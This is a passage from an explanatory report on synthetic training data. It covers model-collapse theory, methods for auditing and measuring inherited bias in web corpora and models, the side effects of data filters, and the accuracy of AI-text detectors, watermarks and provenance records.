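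The theorem requires one real example in every round of training, not one in total. It applies to exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes coin tosses and the bell curve, and assumes that the quantities describing the data are bounded. Jangjoo and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood training of these models on only their own output always ends in collapse.

To see how one example can matter, take the bell curve with a fixed variance, and suppose each round uses M generated values and m real ones. Discard them all afterwards, as under replacement. The real values pull the mean slightly back towards the truth, while random error pushes it away. A larger M weakens the pull, but it also reduces the random error, so the two still balance. When M is much larger than m, the typical error of the mean settles at

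σ / √(2m)

The formula does not include M, the amount of synthetic data, so even an unlimited amount cannot overwhelm the real example. But with one real value per round, the typical error is 0.71σ. Reducing it to 0.1σ takes 50 real values in every round, whereas averaging 100 real values once, with no synthetic data, is just as accurate.

"Preventing collapse" here means that the model does not end up producing a single outcome or drift without limit. The model may still be very inaccurate. For a fair coin with one real toss per round, the formula of Jangjoo and colleagues implies that the model's estimate of the probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

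Rare content is even more likely to disappear. A category that makes up 1% of real data arrives on average once every 100 rounds, as a single example among many. Such an example has only about a 16% chance of having any copies left ten rounds later, so the category would be missing most of the time. Foffano, in an article also titled *Lost in Retraining*, adds that the models in the study differ from realistic neural networks.

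In this theory, regularisation can prevent collapse, as real data can. Developers often use this technique, which penalises extreme parameter values during training. But a model of random counts still collapsed to zero with the form of regularisation that Jangjoo and colleagues tested, while adding a little outside data kept it stable.

Models also train on each other's outputs. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network in which arrows show which model learns from which. In this theory, a model avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced back, directly or through other models, to at least one stable source, meaning real data or a model that no longer changes. If even one of the models it learns from lacks such a connection, the model will collapse, even if it also receives good data from elsewhere.

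For example, a developer might mix a stable dataset with the output of a chatbot that trains only on its own output. The chatbot's errors grow over the generations, and the developer keeps importing them. By contrast, a group of models that all train on each other can remain stable if real data reach one of them and spread from there. The proofs cover linear regression and a broader class of statistical models fitted by minimising an average error, and they assume that training continues indefinitely. They still suggest that a developer should ask where a supplier's model gets its data, as well as how good its current output looks.

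### What average error leaves out

Most of the evidence for accumulation and mixing concerns average error, which can hide the loss of rare content. Suppose a model starts with the same error on every text in a test, and texts about a small language make up one thousandth of that test. If the model's error on those texts doubles and its error on everything else stays the same, the average rises by only 0.1%. A 1% improvement on ordinary English would more than offset that rise.

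Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained successive models on images of faces. Error rose much more slowly when each model's synthetic images were added to the earlier data than when they replaced it. When the data accumulated, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider the danger of collapse exaggerated, but they still expect some rare content to disappear, though they can't say how much or how quickly. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically. They also calculate how long the word-counting model would take to lose every word but one. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed this loss. But the rarest words start to disappear in the first round.

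The experiments also did not test large models trained from scratch over several generations. Kang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models from scratch, but for only one generation, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues followed several generations of far smaller models. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 27 billion parameters over multiple generations, which is closer to current practice, but fine-tuning changes a model much less than training it from scratch. Several researchers also worked on more than one of the main papers in favour of accumulation, so the papers' findings are not fully independent.

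Selection can cause harm as well as prevent it. Filters like those that removed much of the African American Language from web datasets can strip out unusual human writing even when a training set contains no synthetic documents.

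## How bias inherited from people is detected

The most direct way to test whether a model learned a stereotype from human text is to change the text, retrain the model and see whether the stereotype changes. Retraining is expensive, so researchers mostly count what a training set contains, measure associations inside a model, or compare its answers about different groups. These methods give weaker evidence because they can show that the text and the model are skewed in the same direction, but not that the text caused the model's skew.

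### Counting what the data contain

A corpus audit examines the training text itself, including which countries, languages and groups appear in it and how writers describe them. Many audits start with Common Crawl because many developers train on filtered versions of it. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed the archive's director and main engineer about how it selects pages. The engineer said it is "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web. Since 2017, Common Crawl has relied mostly on harmonic centrality, a score that is higher for websites that many others link to, directly or through a few intermediate sites. The crawler is more likely to visit high-scoring sites and collects more of their pages, so a community whose sites attract few links contributes little text. Most of the text is in English,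 partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites often send it their English version. Facebook and the New York Times block the crawler.

Filtered versions are skewed too. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a dataset that Google researchers made from the April 2019 crawl. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages they sampled. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, although tens of millions of people in each country speak English. But a server's location does not reliably show where an author is, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent space on an American server. Differences between languages are easier to establish. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the multilingual version of C4 contains 2.7 trillion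 tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese.

A larger audit shows how hard it is to tell where text comes from. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to assign regions to documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public datasets drawn from Common Crawl, but could do so for only 25.6% of the 30.9 billion documents. They then compared samples of their labels with the server's location and the region declared in the page's code. Even among their most confident labels, all three matched for just 9.1% of pages. Earlier versions of the audit, which analysed about one in fifty of the English documents, also found too little text about the Caribbean on every cultural topic. That gap disappeared when the team analysed all the English documents.

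Audits of dialect depend on a classifier, which can be wrong. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked native speakers of African American Language to check texts from C4 that a classifier had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The tiny shares that audits report for this dialect may therefore be too high, although the classifier may also have missed genuine examples. Among the texts that did have features of the dialect, the speakers thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts.

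An audit can also examine how writers describe a group. In C4, Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned an ethnicity. For "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera. A question-answering model built on T5, which Google had trained on C4, also favored Jewish people over Arabs when it had to choose, for instance, whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that the text caused the model's bias.

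### Associations inside a model

The test that Caliskan and colleagues adapted from psychology, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses word vectors to compare two sets of target words, S and T, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, give an example in which S contains mathematical words such as "algebra", T contains words for the arts such as "poetry", A contains male words and B female ones. The first step is to calculate how much closer each target word c is to the male words than to the female ones:

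g(c) = average similarity of c to the words in A − average similarity of c to the words in B

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The test then compares the two target sets:

effect size = (average g over S − average g over T) / standard deviation of g over all words in S and T

Suppose two words for mathematics have g values of 0.12 and 0.08, and two words for the arts have 0.02 and −0.02. The averages are 0.10 and 0, the standard deviation of all four values is about 0.062, and the effect size is about 1.6. If every g value were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.6, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A large effect size therefore means the two sets are well separated relative to their spread, but the associations themselves may be weak.

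A WEAT score of zero can also mislead. If "algebra" and "poetry" are both close to the male words, while "geometry" and "sculpture" are equally close to the female ones, the mathematics words and the arts words have the same average, so the effect size is zero even though all four words are strongly gendered. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves this weakness in general, and *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) concludes that WEAT can confirm a bias but not measure its size.

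A model's internal associations also do not reliably predict its behaviour. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a comparison of hundreds of trained models that found no consistent correlation between bias in representations and bias in applications. Other studies have found stronger links, and *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes part of the conflict to researchers using different measures for the two kinds of bias.

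### Changing one attribute

In a paired test, the tester changes one attribute of the input, such as a person's religion, keeps everything else the same and compares the model's outputs. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, one more stereotypical than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher probability, and 50% counts as unbiased. In BBQ, the model receives a description of two people from different groups and a question, such as which of them stole something. When the description doesn't reveal the answer, the model should choose "unknown".

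BBQ now barely distinguishes between recent models. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender and occupation, the models answered "unknown" so often that differences between models explained only 0.5% of the variation in scores. When the team added six older or smaller models, the figure rose to 10.8%. Stereotypes can remain despite a good BBQ score, since they reappeared in *ImplicitBBQ* when cues replaced the group labels.

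Other paired tests swap the name on a job application and check whether the model's decision changes. If it does, the name caused the change, but the test doesn't identify the training data responsible. A name can suggest age and social class as well as gender, so the swap may change more than one attribute.

When a decision has a right answer, testers can compare how often the model gets it right for each group. The equal-opportunity gap considers only people who deserve a positive decision:

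true positive rate = qualified people accepted / all qualified people

equal-opportunity gap = true positive rate of group 1 − true positive rate of group 2

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs, and 100 of the men and 50 of the women are qualified. A model accepts 80 of the qualified men (80%) and 30 of the qualified women (60%), a gap of 20 percentage points. If the model accepted 40 of the qualified women, the gap would be zero, although it would accept twice as many qualified men as qualified women.

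The calculation also depends on who decided which applicants were qualified. Suppose the labels came from managers who overlooked 25 qualified women, and the model learned to reject the same women. Then 75 women were actually qualified, and the model accepted 40 of them, or 53%. The true gap is 27 points, but the measured gap is zero because the labels contain the same human bias.

### Tracing a bias to its source

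To connect a bias to particular documents, Brunet and colleagues define a document's contribution as the bias of a model trained on the whole corpus minus the bias of one trained on everything except that document. Retraining once for every document would take far too long, so they estimate the result with influence functions. For one removed example out of n, the standard approximation is

new parameters ≈ old parameters + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L

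Here ∇L is the gradient of the removed example's error, which measures how much that error changes as the parameters change. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the error over the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. In the simplest case, the model is the average of 100 numbers. If the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 105, the formula predicts that removing that number lowers the average to 4.00, while recalculating the average gives 3.99.

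Brunet and colleagues applied a version of this method to word embeddings trained on a simplified Wikipedia and 20 years of New York Times articles. They report that it predicted very accurately how removing documents would change the WEAT score. But the method relies on a simplification specific to one kind of embedding, and it works only when a small part of the data is removed. If a million documents repeat a stereotype, removing any one of them barely changes the score, even if together they cause all of the bias.

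The alternative is to retrain with an entire source changed, as in *Alignment Pretraining* and the fine-tuning swaps by Itzhak and colleagues. These experiments come closest to establishing a cause, but when a source is removed, other text has to replace it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues replaced the removed pages by repeating others, so their comparison also changed how often those other pages appeared. Dodge and colleagues suggest reducing ethnic bias by selecting websites whose language is less skewed, but they did not train a model to test this.

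Outsiders can't run such experiments when a company keeps its data secret, but the model's output may contain clues. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to recognise which dataset a text came from. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl and were filtered similarly, yet the classifier was right 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone it scored 88%. Two machine learning researchers, who each spent about an hour and a half labelling 100 texts, averaged 63%.

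No single feature explained the result. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the texts, accuracy fell from 87% to between 66% and 83%, depending on how freely it could change the format. A program that only counted words was still 63% accurate.

The patterns also carried over into models. Mansour and Heckel took text from models trained on three different datasets and gave it to a classifier trained on the datasets themselves. The classifier identified the right dataset 89.15% of the time, almost as often as it did for the original documents (89.76%). This could help outsiders infer what data a company used for training. In the paper's title, "bias" means any recognisable pattern, including line breaks, so the result doesn't show that a social stereotype came from a particular dataset. A later version, *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*,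 calls the patterns fingerprints instead. All the datasets draw on the same archive, so the differences between them came largely from how developers extracted and filtered the pages.

### Choosing a baseline

Bias is a departure from a baseline, but no unbiased body of text exists to serve as one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) points out that nobody can list everything on the web, so researchers can't draw a representative sample of it. Even a complete copy of the web would over-represent people with the time and means to publish.

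Each test for bias depends on a choice about what an unbiased result would be. Suppose 80% of a country's nurses are women, as are 90% of the nurses in a model's training text and 85% of the nurses in the stories it writes. The stories are less skewed than the training text but more skewed than the real workforce. Compared with an even split, which is the baseline in many paired tests, they are heavily biased. An employer sorting applications might want the even split, while a historian might prefer accuracy about the workforce.

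Different tests of the same models can also give conflicting results. In the experiment by Guey and colleagues, eight of the ten tests detected gender bias about occupations, but they differed in which models they ranked as more biased. On a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement), the eight tests scored 0.07, below the average of 0.12 for random rankings. With so few models and tests, the experiment could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

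The tests might have disagreed because the ten models were too similar to rank, so the team ran six of the tests on only the six older or smaller models, which differed far more in ability. Agreement was still no better than chance, and the team concludes that the tests probably measure different things. Even the direction of the bias depended on the format. When models had to choose between equally good candidates, they mostly favoured women, and in 273 of 278 decisions they favoured working-class applicants. When they wrote freely or had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, they followed the usual male stereotypes. A developer could therefore train a model to pass the hiring test without changing the stereotypes in its stories.

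Some disagreement comes from flaws in the tests. *Lost in Translation* (2026) cites studies showing that many items in standard tests don't clearly express a stereotype and that small wording changes that preserve the meaning can reverse a conclusion.

### When detection becomes filtering

Developers use some of these tools to select training data, so a mistake removes text from that data as well as distorting a measurement.

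To remove offensive pages, C4's developers deleted every document containing a word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues found that the filter removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. In a sample of the deleted documents, only 31% were on largely sexual topics. Others were about medicine, law or same-sex marriage.

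The blocklist did remove some harmful text. Native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues judged a smaller share of the dialect texts inappropriate or stereotyped after filtering than before. Of the 16 newer filters the team also tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English. Both studies identified the dialect with the classifier that had often mislabeled lists of musicians as dialect, so the exact figures are uncertain.

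*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on sentences that at least one of them had flagged. The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often. Because the sample contained only flagged sentences, these figures can't show what share of all text about a group the filters would remove. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they reviewed, but the researchers chose many of those sentences because the filters disagreed on them.

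Quality filters carry tastes of their own. A common type of filter, like the one Ai2 used for Olmo 3, is a classifier that learns to distinguish a small reference set of good text from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, a study from Apple, explain that an ideal classifier of this kind gives each document the score

p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

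where the two terms are the document's probability in the reference set and on the web. Suppose one type of document has a probability of 2 in a million in the reference set and 1 in a million on the web. Its score is 0.67. Another type has probabilities of 10 and 20 in a million, so its score is 0.33, although it is five times as common in the reference set. The filter thus selects text that is unlike the ordinary web, which is not the same as text typical of the reference set.

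In the Apple experiments, stricter filtering generally improved small models' answers to school science questions. But it often made them worse at predicting the reference texts, sometimes worse than a model trained without the filter. Two of the reference sets consisted of answers by OpenAI models, much like part of Ai2's. Filtering for educational text can also remove a dialect almost entirely. Deas and colleagues' classifier labeled 0.03% of documents in FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the part another classifier had selected as educational.

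Very large models may not need such filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The filters helped small models, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can keep junk separate from useful text and still learn something from the junk. Even adding documents with their words in random order improved the larger models.

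Mohri and colleagues project that training on the full archive would overtake training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the amount they cite for the largest current pretraining runs. The projection extends results from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive of 240 trillion, and the crawl dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text. They also mainly measured how well the models predicted other text. Training on everything would keep the dialects and discussions of same-sex marriage that filters remove, along with the mockery and hate speech, but they did not test how this would affect a model's stereotypes.

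## How model-generated data are detected

Web pages rarely come with a record of who or what wrote them. Ai2 could label the synthetic sources in Olmo 3's midtraining data because models had generated them for that purpose, but a developer who crawls the web has to infer from the text itself whether a model was involved. Programs that attempt this, known as detectors, make two kinds of error. A false positive is a human text that the detector flags, and a false negative is a model-written text that it misses. A detector's sensitivity is the share of model-written texts it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts it does not flag.

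### Trained classifiers

Pangram, a commercial detector, is a language model trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Such classifiers learn patterns in word choice and sentence structure. They need no help from the company whose model generated a text, but they need training examples that resemble the texts they will classify.

On test collections, the best classifiers now make very few mistakes. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, give a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, and a false negative rate of 0.34%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 from recent models, and neither made an error. (A test of that size can't rule out an error rate of 1.5%, which would still produce a perfect score about one time in 20.)

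Partial AI involvement is harder to judge. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before the release of ChatGPT, so every flag was a mistake. The detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but they made many more errors when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as a flag. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" and accepting low-confidence verdicts raised the false positive rate about tenfold. A developer who tries to remove all text that a model helped write will therefore lose more human writing than one who removes only wholly generated text.

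Classifiers can also miss text from models whose writing differs from that of the models they were trained on. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared four detectors and chose Pangram's third version. It made no errors on texts of more than 50 words in five languages, but it failed to detect text from two older OpenAI models that only continue text and were never trained as chatbots. Each length category in the comparison contained only 20 AI texts and 20 human ones.

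Ordinary web pages are harder to classify than benchmark texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used a free version of Pangram, built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and set to flag 1% of human texts in a test collection. It flagged 4.5% of English pages crawled before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The errors on mixed-language pages clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector. It caught 72% of AI texts in English but only 36% in other languages.

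The commercial detector Pangram 4 did much better, flagging 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and catching 71% of the same non-English texts. But Pangram charges by the word, so the team couldn't afford to run it on all 5.1 million pages in the study. A developer with trillions of tokens to check would have the same problem.

### Comparing two models' predictions

The Binoculars detector needs no labelled examples. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that models tend to write text that other models can easily predict, so its perplexity is low. Perplexity alone is unreliable, though, because it also depends on the subject. When GPT-4 wrote about a capybara that was an astrophysicist, the words were such an odd combination that the passage had a higher perplexity than typical human writing. The passage would not have surprised someone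 who knew the prompt, but a detector has no access to it.

Binoculars therefore runs two similar models over the text and calculates

score = log(perplexity of the text under model 1) / log(cross-perplexity of models 1 and 2)

The cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model finds the other's predictions at each point in the text. An unusual subject raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so its effect largely cancels out. The score therefore reflects how surprising the actual words are compared with what a model would have chosen in the same place. Human texts score around 1 on average, and Binoculars flags anything below about 0.9 as machine-generated. The capybara passage scored 0.73. On collections of news, stories and student essays, Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000.

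The method works less well on short texts, which give it fewer words to average over. In one dataset, it missed 4% of AI texts at 256 tokens and 20% at 128 (He and Govindan, 2026, *DeGenTWeb*). Editing also makes it less effective. Binoculars flagged 34% of a collection of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, while the free version of Pangram flagged 94%.

In languages that are rare on the web, Binoculars seldom mislabels human writing as machine-generated, but it misses much of the machine text. Hans and colleagues suspect this is because the two Falcon models it uses write those languages badly. Machine translation makes detection harder still, since people can translate a chatbot's answer from English, where detectors work fairly well, into a language where they don't. Detectors are thus least able to find model output in small-language Wikipedias, where it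 could do the most damage if unnoticed.

Binoculars also flags human texts that models have memorized. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and the detector classified three of 11 famous texts as machine-generated. That may be useful for catching plagiarism, but a developer who used the detector to clean a training set would delete some of the best-known human writing in it.

The early worry that detectors mistake non-native speakers' writing for model output has eased. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of English essays by non-native speakers. The detector Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for English learners, and did equally well on versions with corrected grammar.

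### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model adds as it generates text. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, with a new division after each word. The model slightly favours green words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who has the key can count the green words. In a text of T words by someone who doesn't know the key, about half will be green, so the test is

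z = (green words − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 130 of 200 words are green, z is 4.2, which would happen by chance in fewer than one human text in 50,000. A 20-word comment with the same proportion has 13 green words and a z of only 1.3, and about one in eight human comments of that length would have at least 13. If a person rewrites half of the 200 words, the expected number of green words falls to 115 or fewer, and z falls to 2.1 or less. Translating the text into another language replaces every word and removes the pattern.

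Watermarks work in any language and don't depend on how human the text sounds. But Hans and colleagues point out that only someone with full control of the generating model can add one. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, so its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the text. A developer screening a web crawl would also need the watermark keys of every company that uses them. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to circumvent and doubt that laws relying on them will be adequate.

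### From flags to a true share

The share of pages that a detector flags can be far from the share that models wrote. If models wrote 500 of 10,000 English web pages, a detector like the free version of Pangram, with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 95.5%, would flag 360 of those 500 pages and about 428 of the 9,500 that people wrote. It would flag 7.9% of all the pages, although models wrote 5%, and people would have written more than half of the flagged pages.

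*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) made the same point about a competitor that wrongly flagged 9.24% of human texts. When AI text is rare, most of the documents such a detector flags are written by humans. If models had instead written 4,000 of the 10,000 pages, the detector in the example would flag 31.5% of the pages instead of the true 40%, because it would miss more AI pages than it would wrongly flag human ones.

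If both error rates are known, a standard formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share:

true share = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, this gives 0.034 / 0.675, or 5%. The result depends heavily on the error rates. Using the 99% specificity from the test collection instead of the 95.5% measured on real pages would give 9.7%, nearly double the true figure. If a detector is no better than chance, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer.

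*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* builds these corrections into a statistical model. It estimates false positives from 30 Common Crawl snapshots taken before 2022, separately by language, length and type of website, and takes sensitivity from collections of known AI text. The Binoculars detector contributed little. It detected 73% of AI texts in one test collection, but on web pages its estimated sensitivity and specificity added up to about 1, so it was hardly better than chance.

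The weak point is the detector's sensitivity on recent pages. Nobody knows which of these pages models wrote, so a drop in flagged pages could mean either that there is less AI text or that the detector is worse at spotting text from new models. The team had to assume that sensitivity hadn't changed much, and the final estimate's margin of less than one percentage point either way depends on that assumption.

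### How much of the web is AI text

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study from the Pew Research Center, ran the free version of Pangram on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. Dolezal and colleagues sampled websites that the Internet Archive, a digital library, had saved for the first time. He and Govindan looked for whole websites whose prose came mostly from models. The results range from 10% to 35%:

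| Study | What it counted | Date | Share | Corrected for missed AI text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | No |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
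| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | The English-only pages among these | August 2026 | 33% | Yes |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | First half of 2025 | 35% | No |
| He and Govindan | English websites with mostly AI prose | January to July 2026 | 21% | No |

Much of the difference comes from the age of the pages, since a crawl includes pages written before ChatGPT existed. When Bestvater and colleagues kept only pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share rose from 10% to 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and the Pew Research Center notes that these aren't a random subset of the web.

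Pew describes its 35% as broadly in line with the figure from Dolezal and colleagues, but the match is partly coincidental. Pew's figure covers pages from nearly four years, seen in July 2026, while the other covers websites new in the first half of 2025. Dolezal and colleagues also judged each page by its longest paragraph and left out pages where it had fewer than 100 words.

Pew found AI text on 10% of English pages, while another study found it on 33%. Both ran the same free detector on Common Crawl snapshots from the summer of 2026, so the age of the pages can't explain the gap. Short pages explain part of it. Only about 58% of crawled pages have at least 500 characters of main text, and if all the pages that Pew flagged were among these, its share would rise to 17%. The rest probably comes from AI text that Pew missed. Its procedure flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT,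 compared with 4.5% in the other study, and a more cautious procedure usually misses more AI text. If Pew caught half of all AI pages, correcting for this would raise the 17% to about a third, matching the other study. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Pew didn't measure its sensitivity on web pages.

He and Govindan's figure is a minimum because the free detectors they used fail on text from the newest models. A commercial detector would have cost over 300 times as much.

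The amount of AI text in training data also depends on which websites the data come from. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the estimated share of AI text was 27.5% on the least-linked websites and 11.6% on the most-linked ones. It was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu addresses. Common Crawl collects less AI text because it prefers well-linked sites, though these figures already reflect that preference. A developer who favours well-linked or institutional websites would reduce the amount further, but would also lose the small businesses, clubs and personal pages that make up most of the less-linked web. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before.

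A large share of AI text doesn't by itself show harm. Dolezal and colleagues tested several common fears about it on 33 monthly samples. AI pages were more similar to each other in content than human pages were (an average of 0.070 against 0.053), and their tone was much more positive. But months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims or less stylistic variety. The similarity result fits the concern about lost variety, although both scores are low and the study didn't train a model on the pages.

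### Screening many documents at once

A detector that often misclassifies single pages can still classify a collection of pages correctly, as long as its errors aren't all in the same direction. He and Govindan applied the Binoculars detector to 15 pages from each website and trained a simple classifier on the spread of the scores. They missed 15.2% of AI-dominated sites when they used one page per site and 1.5% when they used 15. With 15 pages, they also wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites, including one that hosts the Bible, where averaging doesn't help because the same error repeats on every page.

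Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, tried to score an entire training corpus without deciding who wrote any particular document. Their method uses three statistics:

- Word variety, which is the number of different words relative to the total. It should fall when text is synthetic.
- The tail of the word distribution, or how steeply frequencies drop from common phrases to rare ones. The drop should be steeper in synthetic text.
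- Disagreement between three small language models about how predictable each document is. Models should disagree less about synthetic text.

The score measures how far a corpus is from clean text on all three:

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f contains the three statistics for the corpus, μ contains their averages in clean text, and Σ describes how much each statistic varies and how strongly they vary together. Suppose two of the statistics have a correlation of 0.9 in clean text. If both are two standard deviations below average, the distance is about 2.1. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, the distance is 8.9, because clean text almost never shows that combination.

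Legal contracts, clinical notes and program code are naturally repetitive, so they could look synthetic. Myakala and colleagues compared each kind of text with a clean sample of the same kind and aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%. When they set the threshold using the same 15 documents that defined "clean", the method wrongly flagged 21.1% of legal and clinical texts and 7.8% of code. When they set it using 100 separate documents, the rates fell to 4.4% for legal and clinical texts and 6.7% for code. Careful calibration therefore matters, but the legal and clinical texts were built from templates, and real contracts vary more.

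In tests on small corpora that mixed clean sentences with repetitive, hand-written filler, word variety alone ranked the corpora by contamination slightly more accurately than the combined distance score, which also uses two other statistics. The method includes those two because fluent model output should be harder to detect by vocabulary alone. The team has not yet compared the method with existing detectors such as Binoculars. None of the test data came from models trained over several generations on their own output, so the results apply to synthetic text in general, not to model collapse.

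The experiment also did not show that removing suspect text helps. Myakala and colleagues hid eight invented facts in a corpus that was 70% synthetic, divided it into 37 pieces and removed the highest-scoring pieces first. They then fine-tuned a small model on the rest and asked it for the facts. Before any removal, the model recalled all eight facts with one kind of contamination and seven with the other, which left little room for improvement. After they removed three-quarters of the pieces, it recalled six and five, because the method had started to delete the facts themselves. The team attributes the result to the experiment's design, since the corpus was small enough for the model to memorise the facts despite the contamination.

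Computing time is another obstacle. On a single processor core, the three small models needed 155 to 294 days per billion tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining mix had nearly 6 trillion tokens. Graphics chips and batch processing would make this much faster, but the team had no graphics chips and so couldn't measure by how much.

### Provenance and disclosure

A reliable record of where a text came from would make detection unnecessary. The simplest record is a date. Researchers treat web pages crawled before ChatGPT's release as human-written, and every study described here that measured false positives on web pages used such pages. But the supply of these pages can't grow, and they contain nothing about later events.

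Dolezal and colleagues suggest that new text carry cryptographic proof of human origin, along the lines of C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. A signature makes later tampering visible but does not prove that a person composed the words, since someone can sign a chatbot's answer. Copying the text into a new page also loses the record. Most existing pages have no such record, so a developer who accepted only signed text would have very little to train on.

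Developers can disclose only the synthetic data they know about. The EU's AI Act requires companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. In the template, companies report whether they used synthetic data that they generated themselves or had others generate, what kinds of data these were, and which models produced them. Knowing which models were used helps because subliminal learning, which content checks can miss, happens mostly between models with the same base. This part of the template does not cover AI text that a crawler collected unnoticed, since the company did not generate it and may not know it is there.

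### Authorship and bias as measurement problems

For a text that came wholly from a person or wholly from a model, the question of authorship has a true answer, even if nobody else can observe it. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. The author knows what happened, but the detector's score can't settle it for anyone else. Researchers can still measure how often a detector is wrong, by generating texts themselves or using old ones, and then correct an estimate for a whole collection. (Documents with both human and model authors are less clear-cut, because someone has to decide how much editing counts.)

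A better detector would bring researchers closer to agreement about how much of the web models wrote, because that question has a factual answer. Bias is easier to measure, since researchers can count a model's answers as precisely as they like, but no fact determines which baseline is right. A more precise bias test would therefore not resolve disagreements about the baseline.

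## Whether training on model outputs amplifies human bias

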